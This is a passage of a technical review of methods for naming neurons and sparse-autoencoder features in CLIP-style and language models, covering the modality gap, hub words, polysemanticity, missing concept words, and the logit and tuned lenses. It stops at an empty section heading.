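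If we subtract the centre and then rescale each offset to length 1, as SpLiCE does, the order of the words can change. Before rescaling, a word with $d \cdot u_c = 0.30$ and an offset of length 0.8 ranks above a word with 0.27 and an offset of length 0.6. After rescaling, it ranks below, with a score of 0.375 against 0.45. We can't determine from the algebra which ranking is right, because that depends on whether the length of an offset is meaningful.

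A constant on the image side is more troublesome. If the direction contains a share $a$ of the image centre, so that $d = a\mu_I + v$, then

$$d \cdot t_c = \text{constant} + a\,(\mu_I \cdot u_c) + v \cdot u_c.$$

The middle term differs between words, and it favours the same words for every direction that contains this share of the centre. It disappears only when $\mu_I$ is removed from the direction, not when the text centre is subtracted.

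### Hubness and closing the gap

Words that benefit from such a term can become hubs, a few points that are the nearest neighbours of far too many others. Hubness is a known problem in high-dimensional spaces. In a set of feature labels, it would appear as one word assigned to many unrelated features, which is easy to check by counting how many features each word labels.

Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, studied a version of this in zero-shot classification. A popular way to close the gap is to move the two kinds of embedding towards each other along the vector between their centres, $g = \mu_I - \mu_T$. With correction strength $\alpha$, an image $x$ becomes $x - \alpha g$ and a class name $t_c$ becomes $t_c + \alpha g$. Before the vectors are rescaled, the new score is

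$$x \cdot t_c + \alpha\, x \cdot g - \alpha\, g \cdot t_c - \alpha^2 \lVert g \rVert^2.$$

For a given image, the only added term that depends on the class is $-\alpha\, g \cdot t_c$. This term raises the scores of some class names whatever the image shows.

Across ten datasets, increasing $\alpha$ steadily shrank the average gap, but accuracy rose only slightly before it fell. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the classifier tended to assign more images to classes with larger bonuses, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. At the least accurate setting for each dataset, the correction turned 33,804 correct predictions into errors, and on average 67% of a dataset's new errors went to five classes. Subtracting the bonus made the predictions less concentrated on every dataset and recovered part of the lost accuracy on most of them, which is good evidence that the bonus was a cause of these errors.

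So a smaller average gap between image and text embeddings is weak evidence that nearest-word labels have become more reliable. Sato and colleagues tested class predictions rather than names for SAE features, but the same algebra applies because both tasks pick the highest-scoring text embedding from a fixed set.

The remedies they tried were only partly successful. Centring images and text separately removed nearly all of the dependence on $\alpha$, but also changed the uncorrected model's accuracy by an amount that varied with the dataset. A scoring rule that penalises candidates close to many items roughly halved the loss from overcorrection. CLIPRefine, which trains CLIP further to reduce the gap between images and text, maintained or improved accuracy, so whether closing the gap harms accuracy depends on the method used.

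Centring also matters when we use a word to search for images, because $(t_c - \mu_T) \cdot x$ subtracts a different amount, $\mu_T \cdot x$, from each image's score. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) use this correction to find images of a concept, but warn that it is unnecessary or adds noise for some vision-language models.

### One concept, two directions

Centring subtracts the same vector from every embedding of one kind. It can't help if the gap differs from concept to concept.

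Suppose that the text directions for "violin" and "cello" are (1, 0) and (0.77, 0.64), and that images of violins lie along (0.49, 0.87). The image direction has a cosine similarity of 0.49 with "violin" and 0.93 with "cello", so the nearest word is wrong even though "violin" is among the candidates. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the difference between the image and text directions for a concept will seldom point so directly toward another word. But it lowers the right word's score, which makes it easier for a related word to score higher.

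Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, measured the size of these discrepancies, which they call cross-modal feature heterogeneity. They trained separate SAEs on image embeddings and caption embeddings, so that the directions could differ between the two. They then matched image features to text features in two ways, neither of which used the directions themselves.

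One was co-activation, the correlation between the strength of an image feature and that of a text feature across paired images and captions. Feature pairs with higher correlations had more similar directions, but even at correlations of 0.8 and above, their cosine distances (1 minus the cosine similarity) were centred well above zero. This held for CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, and for larger versions of each. In one example, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine distance of 0.42.

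The other method used the object annotations in MS-COCO. Lee and colleagues took the 65 categories with at least 50 images showing the object and 50 captions mentioning it. For each category, they independently picked the image feature that best separated images with the object from those without it, and the text feature that best separated captions mentioning the object from those that didn't. The mean cosine distance between the two features' directions was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees.

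Image and text features would be some distance apart even if every concept had a single direction, because two SAEs trained on the same data do not learn identical features. To measure this effect, Lee and colleagues trained two SAEs per modality from different random starting points and compared features whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.6. The mean distance was 0.168 between two image SAEs and 0.170 between two text SAEs, compared with 0.560 between an image SAE and a text SAE. Training noise therefore explains only a small part of the distance between image and text features.

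Its exact size is less certain. When Lee and colleagues kept only pairs in which both features were among the 5% most reproducible across training runs, the mean distance fell to about 0.27. Only about 4% of the pairs met this condition, and the same filter would presumably also shrink the distances within a modality. Still, the drop suggests that well-learned concepts have better aligned directions than the averages imply. In the comparison by category, the image feature that best detects ovens might be a feature for kitchens, while the text feature responds to the word "oven", so part of the 0.511 could be a difference in meaning.

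A cosine distance of 0.511 is a cosine similarity of 0.489, far above the chance level of about 0.18 for 20,000 random vectors. This may be why Discover-then-Name often works. Lee and colleagues did not test how often the discrepancy changes a label, so their result is a reason to distrust labels that only narrowly beat the next-closest word, but it does not give an error rate for nearest-word naming.

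### What this does to a shared autoencoder

Many researchers train a single SAE on image and text embeddings together, hoping that each feature will represent one concept in both. Lee and colleagues show mathematically why this tends to fail, under the simplifying assumption that very few concepts are active at once. An SAE with enough features reconstructs the embeddings best when it uses separate features for a concept's image direction and its text direction. A picture of a jet and a caption about a jet then activate different features.

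If the SAE has fewer features than there are directions, some directions have to share a feature. When all concepts are equally strong, the SAE tends to group directions that are close in angle, which may belong to different concepts.

Some methods add a training penalty that encourages the SAE to use the same features for images and text. Lee and colleagues analysed two such penalties for a single concept whose image and text directions have cosine similarity $\rho$. Once the penalty is strong enough, the best solution replaces both directions with their average. The SAE then loses $(1-\rho)/2$ of the concept's squared strength when it reconstructs either one, or about 26% for $\rho = 0.489$. At that value, the averaged direction has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with each original, so a name found for it would describe a compromise between the image and text directions rather than either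 one.

Lee and colleagues propose keeping the two SAEs separate and then matching their features one to one to maximize total correlation. The matching renumbers the features without changing their directions. To test it, they retrieved captions for images by comparing feature activations. The right caption came first 16.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% for a shared SAE and 7.1% for the better of the two penalties. Without matching, the separate SAEs scored 0.0%, as expected when the numbering is arbitrary.

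This suggests naming an image feature by instead finding its partner in the text SAE and seeing which words activate that partner. The name would then depend on which features fire together in real image–caption pairs, and their directions would not need to be similar. However, the matching paired the two independently picked features for only 29 of the 65 COCO categories, although a shared SAE used the same feature for both in only 16. The matching could also make the co-occurrence error, for example by pairing a wave feature with a surfboard feature.

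### High scores for absent concepts

Even if the directions were perfectly aligned, an image's high similarity with the word "tail" might not mean that the image shows a tail. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CLIP's scores depend on the concept being visible or only on the class of object it usually belongs to.

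They chose pairs of classes and a concept closely tied to one of them, such as a part of an animal or an arch in a style of architecture. They then compared three groups of images: the tied class with the concept visible, the same class with the concept not visible, and the other class, which never has it. They drew random images for each combination ten times. The average scores were:

| Dataset | Tied class, concept visible | Tied class, concept not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
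|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (monuments) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons within the tied class in which images without the concept scored higher on average than images with it. Guessing would give 50%, so the score was useless for the bird parts and only slightly informative elsewhere. Changing the class, by contrast, moved the average score by 1.4 to 4.4 points. So a high score for "beak" mostly indicates that the image shows a bird.

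The test probably made CLIP look somewhat worse than it is. A part is often out of view because the photograph is a close-up of something else, and Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that close-ups tend to raise the scores. The concepts were also mostly parts of objects, so the result may not hold for whole objects or colours. But the scores for single images supported the same conclusion. Raw similarity detected the concept within its class with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Kazmierczak and colleagues gave more weight to the attention heads that responded at the concept's location, the AUC rose only to between 0.53 and 0.60.

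A direction close to "beak" could therefore easily be a direction for birds. Rao and colleagues found similar associations when they used their named features to explain classifications. The most influential concepts for a picture of a glacier included "alps" and "everest". Such names indicate what a scene resembles, but a reader who takes them as a list of its contents will be misled.

### Training CLIP to be sparse

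All of these methods try to interpret a space that nobody designed to be interpretable. Rotating all of CLIP's image and text embeddings in the same way leaves every similarity between them unchanged, so ordinary training gives the individual coordinates no particular meaning.

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, remove this freedom by changing the training itself. They set negative coordinates of the final embedding to zero and make the embedding much longer, with 55,296 coordinates instead of 768. Otherwise the model learns from matching images and captions as before. The similarity of an image $x$ and a text $t$, before their lengths are taken into account, is then

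$$x \cdot t = \sum_i x_i t_i, \qquad x_i, t_i \ge 0.$$

No term in the similarity score can be negative, and a coordinate contributes only if both the image and the text activate it. A pair can therefore score highly only through shared coordinates. Because training rewards high scores for matching pairs and low scores for mismatched ones, it favors features that respond to the same concept in both modalities. In the sparser of the two large models that Qin and colleagues trained, an input activates about 0.5% of the coordinates.

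Most features in this model respond to both images and text, and they already did so after 1% of training. Papadimitriou and colleagues had earlier found that most features in SAEs trained on ordinary CLIP embeddings fired only for images or only for text. To name a feature, Qin and colleagues run a list of 98,619 words through the text encoder and see which words activate the feature most. Because the words are inputs to the feature, the name no longer depends on an angle between an image direction and a text direction.

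The two sparse models classified images about as accurately as an ordinary model of the same design, averaging 75.6% and 75.1% over six zero-shot benchmarks, compared with 75.1%. They did worse at retrieval. The first sparse model put the right COCO caption at the top for 59.9% of images, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary model. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models mostly capture a picture's main subject, whereas COCO captions often mention several things. If so, the features may record minor objects poorly, which would make them less useful for describing an image fully.

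As Qin and colleagues acknowledge, the approach does not help explain existing CLIP models, because a newly trained sparse model has different features. They also judged the agreement between words and images by inspection, without reporting how many names were right. One of their examples shows that a shared feature can still get a misleading name. The feature responds to pictures of British currency, buildings and food, and they call it "British", but most of the words that activate it are names of cities. An automatic rule that takes the top word would probably name the whole feature after a single city.

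## Units with several meanings and concepts with no word

A nearest-word label can be fully right only if the unit has a single meaning and the list contains a word for it. Many units respond to several unrelated things, and others have one meaning that no word on the list expresses. It is hard to tell from the label alone which of these has happened.

### Superposition

A layer can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. A later layer can detect a concept by taking the inner product of the activation with the concept's direction. If only the second concept is present, the result is 1 for that concept and −0.5 for the other two, so a layer that discards negative values identifies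 it correctly. If the second and third concepts are both present, the activation is (−1, 0), and its inner product with each of their directions is only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are active at once.

Neither neuron here corresponds to a single concept. The second neuron's activation is 0.87 for the second concept and −0.87 for the third, so one word could not describe it.

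Barez and colleagues add a causal condition to the definition of a polysemantic neuron. Two distinct concepts must both produce high activations, and intervening on those activations must change behaviour associated with both concepts. A neuron that fires for cats and cars but affects the output only for cats would not qualify. Most evidence on polysemantic units concerns only what makes them fire, so it does not test the causal condition.

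### One label for two meanings

Suppose a unit responds to snow and to dogs, and each of its top images shows one or the other. Let "snow" be at (1, 0, 0), "dog" at (0, 1, 0) and "husky" at (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). If a share $s$ of the top images show snow, their average embedding is $(s,\ 1-s,\ 0)$. Its inner products with the three words are $s$, $1-s$ and 0.6:

| Images showing snow | "snow" | "dog" | "husky" | Label |
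|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | snow |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | husky |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | dog |

When one of a unit's two meanings dominates, the label describes only that one. When 40% to 60% of the images are of snow, the label is "husky", even if none of the images shows a husky. The cosine similarity at an even split is still 0.85, so the score is little help in detecting the mistake.

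SemanticLens averages embeddings in this way. CLIP-Dissect scores each image separately, but it can produce the same compromise. Suppose a unit responds to both snow and dogs. CLIP gives "snow" a probability of 0.8 on a snow picture and 0.001 on a dog picture, and gives "husky" 0.1 on both. If both images have full weight, the logarithms add up to −7.1 for "snow" and −4.6 for "husky", so "husky" scores higher unless the penalty for common words reverses the order. Contrastive labelling doesn't solve the problem, because it removes things the unit does not respond to, and this unit responds to both snow and dogs.

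*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports a real neuron similar to the one in the example. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers of a ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Methods that used only the images that activated the neuron most strongly missed its response to dogs.

To measure how much such omissions matter, Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron to zero and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on every image. Of the 50,000 images, the 100 that activated a neuron most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect on average, and the top tenth accounted for 31%. A label can therefore fit the top images perfectly and still leave most of the neuron's effect unexplained.

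### FALCON's 20%

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, asked which neurons can be explained. Their method, FALCON, matches a neuron's top images to captions from a large web collection and looks for words that the images share. This requires enough strongly activating images, so they selected only the neurons that exceeded a high threshold on more than ten images, about 20% of the total.

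The criterion behind that figure measures only how strongly a neuron fires, not whether it has a clear meaning. The share of neurons that met it ranged from 0.7% in an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier to 25.6% in BYOL, a network trained without class labels. The 0.7% surely underestimates how many neurons people can describe, since crowdworkers gave CLIP-Dissect's labels for ResNet-50 neurons fairly good ratings. But some neurons that fired strongly responded to things with no apparent common theme, such as mushrooms and water towers for one neuron and rockets and morels for another.

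Pairs of neurons were often easier to name than single neurons. One neuron responded to both fly agaric mushrooms and corals. The images that strongly activated both this neuron and the rocket-and-morel neuron showed only morels, while those that strongly activated it and a different neuron showed coral reefs. We would expect this under superposition, since a concept spread over several neurons should be easier to identify from their combination.

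But naming groups has practical drawbacks. Bouanani and colleagues object that FALCON must search through combinations of neurons and that its thresholds are sensitive to the model and dataset. *CoSy* (2024) evaluated labelling methods on a ResNet18 and could apply FALCON only to layers 2 to 4.

### Labels that are weighted sums

Oikarinen and Weng's own remedy is to describe a neuron with several concepts at once. Their method, Linear Explanations, predicts the activation on an image $x$ as

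$$a(x) \approx w_1 P(c_1 \mid x) + w_2 P(c_2 \mid x) + \dots,$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the image contains concept $c_i$. The probabilities come either from human annotations or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that scores each concept independently. The method fits the weights to activations across the whole range, not just the highest ones. It then builds a short list of at most ten concepts, stopping when another would add little.

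On new images, the predictions from Linear Explanations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the activations of ResNet-50 neurons, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.09 for MILAN. A stricter test replaced each neuron's activation with the prediction and measured how much the network's loss changed. On a scale where always predicting the neuron's average scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1, Linear Explanations scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02. Describing a neuron with several concepts works better than using one, but even the longer descriptions miss most of what the neuron contributes.

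The number of terms in a sum can also differ from the number of meanings a unit has. With class names as the vocabulary, the explanation of neuron 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. These three terms probably stand in for a single concept, snow, which is not an ImageNet class. The dogs are a separate meaning, but the formula doesn't show that.

Sums also cannot express that two concepts must appear together. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) had earlier combined concepts into formulas using AND, OR and NOT, which can distinguish "snow and dog" from "snow or dog". Oikarinen and Weng object that these formulas require turning activations into on/off values, which discards how strong the activations were.

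### Splitting activations into clusters

Another approach is to sort the inputs that activate a unit into groups and label each group. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this for language models:

1. Collect 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the unit's activations.
2. Embed the excerpts and divide them into five clusters.
3. Show a language model the 20 strongest excerpts from each cluster and ask for a description.

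Kopf and colleagues applied this procedure to a GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had called "possibly monosemantic". Its clusters included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. Because the procedure always returns five clusters, the researchers also measure how similar the five descriptions are. A low average similarity indicates that the unit has several meanings.

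Their control experiment shows why several labels need a stricter test than one. They generated text for each description and measured how well the neuron's activation separated it from ordinary text, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect. The best of a neuron's five descriptions averaged 0.85, but the best of five descriptions taken from other neurons still reached 0.65. Averaging over all five gave 0.65 for the neuron's own descriptions and 0.52 for the borrowed ones. The descriptions contain information about the neuron, but many are weak, and reporting only the best one overstates how well the method works.

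The number of clusters can also vary from neuron to neuron. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had a language model break a broad description into single conditions and then grouped similar ones. They found 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron on average in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, but 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The exact counts depend on how finely the language model divides a description.

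Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested whether such clusters can be told apart. They took 50 random neurons from one layer of Gemma 3 4B and divided each neuron's activations into 16 clusters according to which other neurons in the layer fired at the same time. They then gave a language model the ten strongest examples from each of two clusters and asked it which cluster another example came from. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

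In a harder version, the judge saw only text that activated the four other neurons most closely associated with each cluster, and no examples from the clusters. It was still right 76% of the time. As with FALCON's pairs, a few neurons firing together can often indicate which of a neuron's meanings is present.

Clusters that a judge can tell apart may still be closely related, so a neuron with sixteen distinguishable clusters need not have sixteen unrelated meanings. Neuron 5039, which was not part of this test, fires on "red", "transparent", "display", "visible", "appear" and "redirect". Several of these words concern what can be seen, while "red" and "redirect" share their first letters. Shabalin and Piotrowski also note that some activations fit no theme, so cluster labels rarely account for everything that activates a neuron.

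### What learned features solve

SAEs are meant to replace neurons with directions that each have one meaning. *Circuit Insights* (2025) cites work that found SAE features more monosemantic and easier to interpret than neurons. But in Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, neurons were about as consistent as learned features when only the strongest activations were used, and fell behind only when weaker activations were included.

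The learned features in that comparison came from transcoders, which learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input using a few active features at a time. SAEs instead reconstruct a layer's activations. In the later layers of the models tested, typically about half or more of the feature activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron. Most of the other features did not reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random start. In a transcoder with about a million features, only 22,000 recurred, close to the layer's neuron count of 20,480, which counts positive and negative activations separately. A clean label for a feature that does not recur might therefore describe the product of one training run more than the network.

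Still, transcoders isolated some concepts that no single neuron did. Three neurons in Gemma fired on the Russian word for "red", but each also responded to other things, whereas some transcoder features responded only to "red". For specific two-word phrases, the example that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase 76% of the time, compared with almost never for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such concepts.

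Learned features can also remain polysemantic. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) found a feature that responds to Ajax the football club, HMS Ajax and the Greek hero. The label "Ajax" matches all three but doesn't show that they share only a name.

### Missing words

Some units that look polysemantic may have a single meaning that we have no word for. Mushrooms and water towers both have a broad top on a narrow stem. If FALCON's neuron responds to that shape, listing the two objects separately would misdescribe it.

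The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes *Network Dissection*'s need for a comprehensive concept list as a strong assumption. Embedding-based methods make the list easier to extend, but the effect of a missing concept depends on the method. Discover-then-Name replaces the missing word with a single substitute, as when "bridge" became "prague". SpLiCE describes an image as a weighted sum of concepts, so it can spread a missing one over several related words. In the earlier toy space, it would describe "canine" as equal parts "dog" and "wolf", the same description it would give an image containing both.

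The source of the list also affects which concepts it covers. SpLiCE takes its words and phrases from captions, so its list should cover more visual concepts than Discover-then-Name's list of common English words, but it can only include concepts that people mention in captions. Labels read from a language model's unembedding are even more restricted, because each has to be a single token.

A longer list of concepts can help. Oikarinen and Weng replaced annotations for ImageNet classes and their broader categories with SigLIP scores for a list that included 6,800 nouns, and the average correlation on ResNet-50 rose from 0.29 to 0.38. They think part of the gain came from similarities between the SigLIP model that produced the explanations and the model that tested them.

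### Too general or too specific

A list can contain words related to a unit's meaning but none at the right level of detail. Suppose a unit fires on the 300 waterbird pictures in a dataset with 1,000 bird pictures, 60 of which show herons, and the list includes "bird" and "heron" but not "waterbird". The label "bird" covers every picture that activates the unit, but 70% of bird pictures do not activate it. Every heron picture activates the unit, but herons account for only a fifth of its activations.

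Labels based on the images that activate a neuron most probably tend to be too specific when most of those images come from one narrow group. Oikarinen and Weng found a neuron that responds mainly to birds, but to different kinds at different activation levels. Naming it after the kind that activates it most would leave out the others.

No single level of detail would suit every unit. Shin and Kim's SAE has separate features for the critical reception of media, reviews of music, and the number 21. A concept list with nothing more specific than "review" and "number" would give the first two features the same name and make the third seem far broader than it is.

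### Specialist vocabularies

Kalibhat and colleagues suggest that FALCON could explain networks for chest X-rays by using a medical image–text model and words from radiology reports. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on image embeddings from such a model, MedCLIP. They decided against matching the SAE's decoder vectors to words because a robust medical vocabulary was too difficult to build, so they asked MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, to describe each feature's top images.

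They then gave MedGemma each description with a balanced mix of images that did and did not activate the feature, and asked which images matched. Its accuracy exceeded 70% for 21 features with different descriptions, reaching 82% on the best one. Only two of MedCLIP's original coordinates passed 70%. Since the same model wrote and tested the descriptions, the test could miss an error it made in both steps. The descriptions also overlap, with one feature called "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" (fluid in the lungs with an enlarged heart) and another "Cardiomegaly with pulmonary edema". Free descriptions avoid the missing-word problem, but different descriptions may still refer to the same concept.

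### Returning no label

A labelling method should be able to leave a unit unnamed. Shin and Kim show a language model the ten sentences that most activate a feature and ask what theme they share. The model must return "Unlabelable" if there is no clear common theme.

This verdict may arise because the feature mixes meanings, responds to something the language model fails to detect, or has no consistent meaning. Clustering the sentences could help identify features that mix meanings. The check can also produce a label when the sentences share no concept, because language models are good at finding themes in unrelated text. A simple control would be to submit random groups of sentences and count how often the model still produces a label.

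When the best label for a unit is uncertain, offering a set of candidates is different from leaving the unit unnamed. The candidates are alternatives to each other, whereas a polysemantic unit needs several labels at once.

### How much the labels cover

When a method can leave units unlabeled, its results should include the share of all working units that received a label and the rule for accepting one. Shin and Kim report coherent labels for most features, but only among those that had passed a filter for distinct directions. About 30% of the 8,192 features in the *MedSAE* SAE never fired, which leaves roughly 5,700 working features. The 21 distinct descriptions that passed the 70% mark are few by comparison, even if some features shared a description.

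The share of units that have labels can understate coverage when some units fire much more often than others. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, the features that closely matched a neuron made up 9% of the dictionary but 64% of all feature activations. Labelling only those features would therefore cover most of the activations while leaving 91% of the dictionary unlabelled.

Counting labeled units can also overstate coverage, because a label may describe only a small part of what a unit does. If every neuron in a ResNet-50 had a label that correctly described its top 100 images, coverage by count would be 100%, but the labels would leave nearly all of the neurons' effect unexplained.

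## The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens labels a language model's activations by comparing them with the token vectors in the unembedding. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 to examine GPT-2, and researchers have since used it to study how models reason and which language they use internally.

### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

The logit lens treats an activation from an earlier layer as if it came from the last one:

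1. Run the model on a text and record the residual-stream vector $h_\ell$ at one token position after layer $\ell$.
2. Apply the normalisation that precedes the unembedding. It rescales the vector to a standard length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives each token a score, or logit.
4. Rank the tokens by score. To get probabilities, make each token's probability proportional to $e$ raised to its score.

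In one line, the scores are

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

Some studies, including *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), leave out the normalisation. This can change the ranking of tokens because the normalisation's learned scaling factors differ between coordinates.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, the top token for the activation at the word "Tower" is "France", and "Paris" is third. Neither is a likely next word after "The Eiffel Tower", so a readout can reflect what the model has retrieved about a subject as well as its prediction of the next word.

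The logit lens is a nearest-concept method that uses the model's own tokens as labels, and many of these tokens are only pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, so no single label could name that concept.

The scores are inner products, so they depend on the length of a token's vector as well as its angle to the activation. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that token vectors in the largest Llama-2 model have a mean length of 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23, while normalised activations have a length of about 90. Suppose that a token one standard deviation longer than average has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with an activation, and a token one standard deviation shorter than average has 0.26. The shorter token is closer in angle, but the longer one ranks higher because its length times its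 cosine is 0.350, compared with 0.335 for the shorter one. Multiplying by the activation's length of 90 gives a logit difference of 1.3, which makes the longer token nearly four times as probable.

The model computes its output from the same inner products, so they are the right measure for predicting the next token. They are less suitable for finding the concept that an activation most resembles, because they depend on the length of each token's vector, which has nothing to do with resemblance.

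Much of an activation may also have little effect on the scores. In the middle layers of Llama-2, Wendler and colleagues found that the typical cosine between an activation and a token vector was about 20% as large as that between two token vectors. The parts of an activation that are nearly perpendicular to the token vectors barely affect the scores, though later layers may still use them.

### The assumption of shared coordinates

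Each layer adds an update $F_k(h_k)$ to the residual stream, so the model's real output is

$$W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}\Bigl(h_\ell + \sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k(h_k)\Bigr).$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that the logit lens amounts to setting the sum of the later layers' updates to zero. It gives a good label only if layer $\ell$ already represents a concept along the direction the unembedding uses for it. Suppose the unembedding has "cat" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1), but a middle layer stores "cat" along (0, 1) and later layers rotate it to (1, 0). The model will output "cat", but the logit lens will label the middle layer "dog", with a cosine similarity of 1.

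Residual connections make the assumption roughly true near the end of the network. What one layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer changes it, and after the last few layers the vector has to be in a form the unembedding can decode. An early activation has yet to receive most of its updates. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that earlier layers don't have to match the unembedding, so they can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation.

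The readouts of real models mostly fit this account. In the first half of Llama-2's layers, the logit lens gives a nearly uniform distribution over the 32,000 tokens, so the top-ranked token means very little. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) likewise found that tokens decoded from Llama made more sense from the middle layers onwards.

The problem extends much further in some models. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 in their example. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. A user who did not know this could mistake a copy of the input for the model's current prediction.

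Even a plausible readout can be biased towards the same tokens on every input. If the remaining layers add a vector $b$ on average, the logit lens omits $w_t \cdot b$ from the score of a token with unembedding vector $w_t$. This term is the same for every input but differs between tokens, much like the term that creates hub words in CLIP's space. To measure the bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the token probabilities over a large sample of text and compared the averages from each layer with those of the final output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

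### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to learn a correction for each layer. Their tuned lens first multiplies the activation by a matrix $A_\ell$ and adds a vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ can make up for the average update that the logit lens omits, and the matrix $A_\ell$ can rotate and rescale directions. In the toy example, a rotation of 90 degrees would restore the label "cat". Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, so that the readout's token probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. This training requires ordinary text but no human labels.

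The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in every model family tested, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether it uses the same directions as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions whose removal most changed the tuned lens's readout and removed each one from the model's activations. The effects on the readout and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the tuned lens does not depend on information the model doesn't use, but it does not show that the lens's top token describes what the activation represents.

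The main objection to the tuned lens is that it is trained to match the model's final output, which can differ from what a middle layer represents. Suppose a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. A middle layer might represent "heart", but the tuned lens is trained to produce the final answer, "four", at that layer if it can. Barez and colleagues and Petrowitsch and colleagues both cite experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which the tuned lens skipped such intermediate steps more than the logit lens did. Gurnee and colleagues instead proposed the Jacobian lens, which corrects each layer according to how small changes in its activations affect the output.

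The logit lens can give the wrong word because the layer uses different coordinates from the final layer, while the tuned lens can give a word that only later layers will compute. If both lenses give the same intermediate concept, and it is not the final answer, neither mistake is a likely explanation.

### Labels for weights and features

The same projection can label parts of the model without running it on any text. In the feed-forward part of a transformer layer, each neuron adds an output vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Multiplying this vector by the unembedding gives the tokens that the neuron promotes. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite earlier work that found interpretable concepts in such lists of tokens, and other work that extended the approach to many more of a transformer's weights. For an SAE feature, the vector to project is the decoder vector.

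If a feature adds $z\,d$ to the residual stream, its direct effect on token $t$'s logit is

$$z\,(w_t \cdot d),$$

as long as the normalisation doesn't change much. But later layers also read the stream, and the feature may alter their updates. A list of promoted tokens leaves out this indirect effect. It can therefore be quite accurate for a feature in the last layers and nearly irrelevant for an early feature whose main role is to supply information to later layers. This may be why Liu and Deng found almost no features with coherent output tokens in the earliest layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

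The label of a whole activation can also differ from the labels of all the features in it. Suppose one active feature adds 3 to the score of "king" and 2 to that of "queen", while another adds 3 to "woman" and 2 to "queen". The totals are 3 for "king", 3 for "woman" and 4 for "queen", so the logit lens labels the activation "queen", although neither feature has "queen" as its top token. The label is reasonable as a prediction of the next word, but it doesn't show that the model has a feature for queens.

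### Checks on written reasoning

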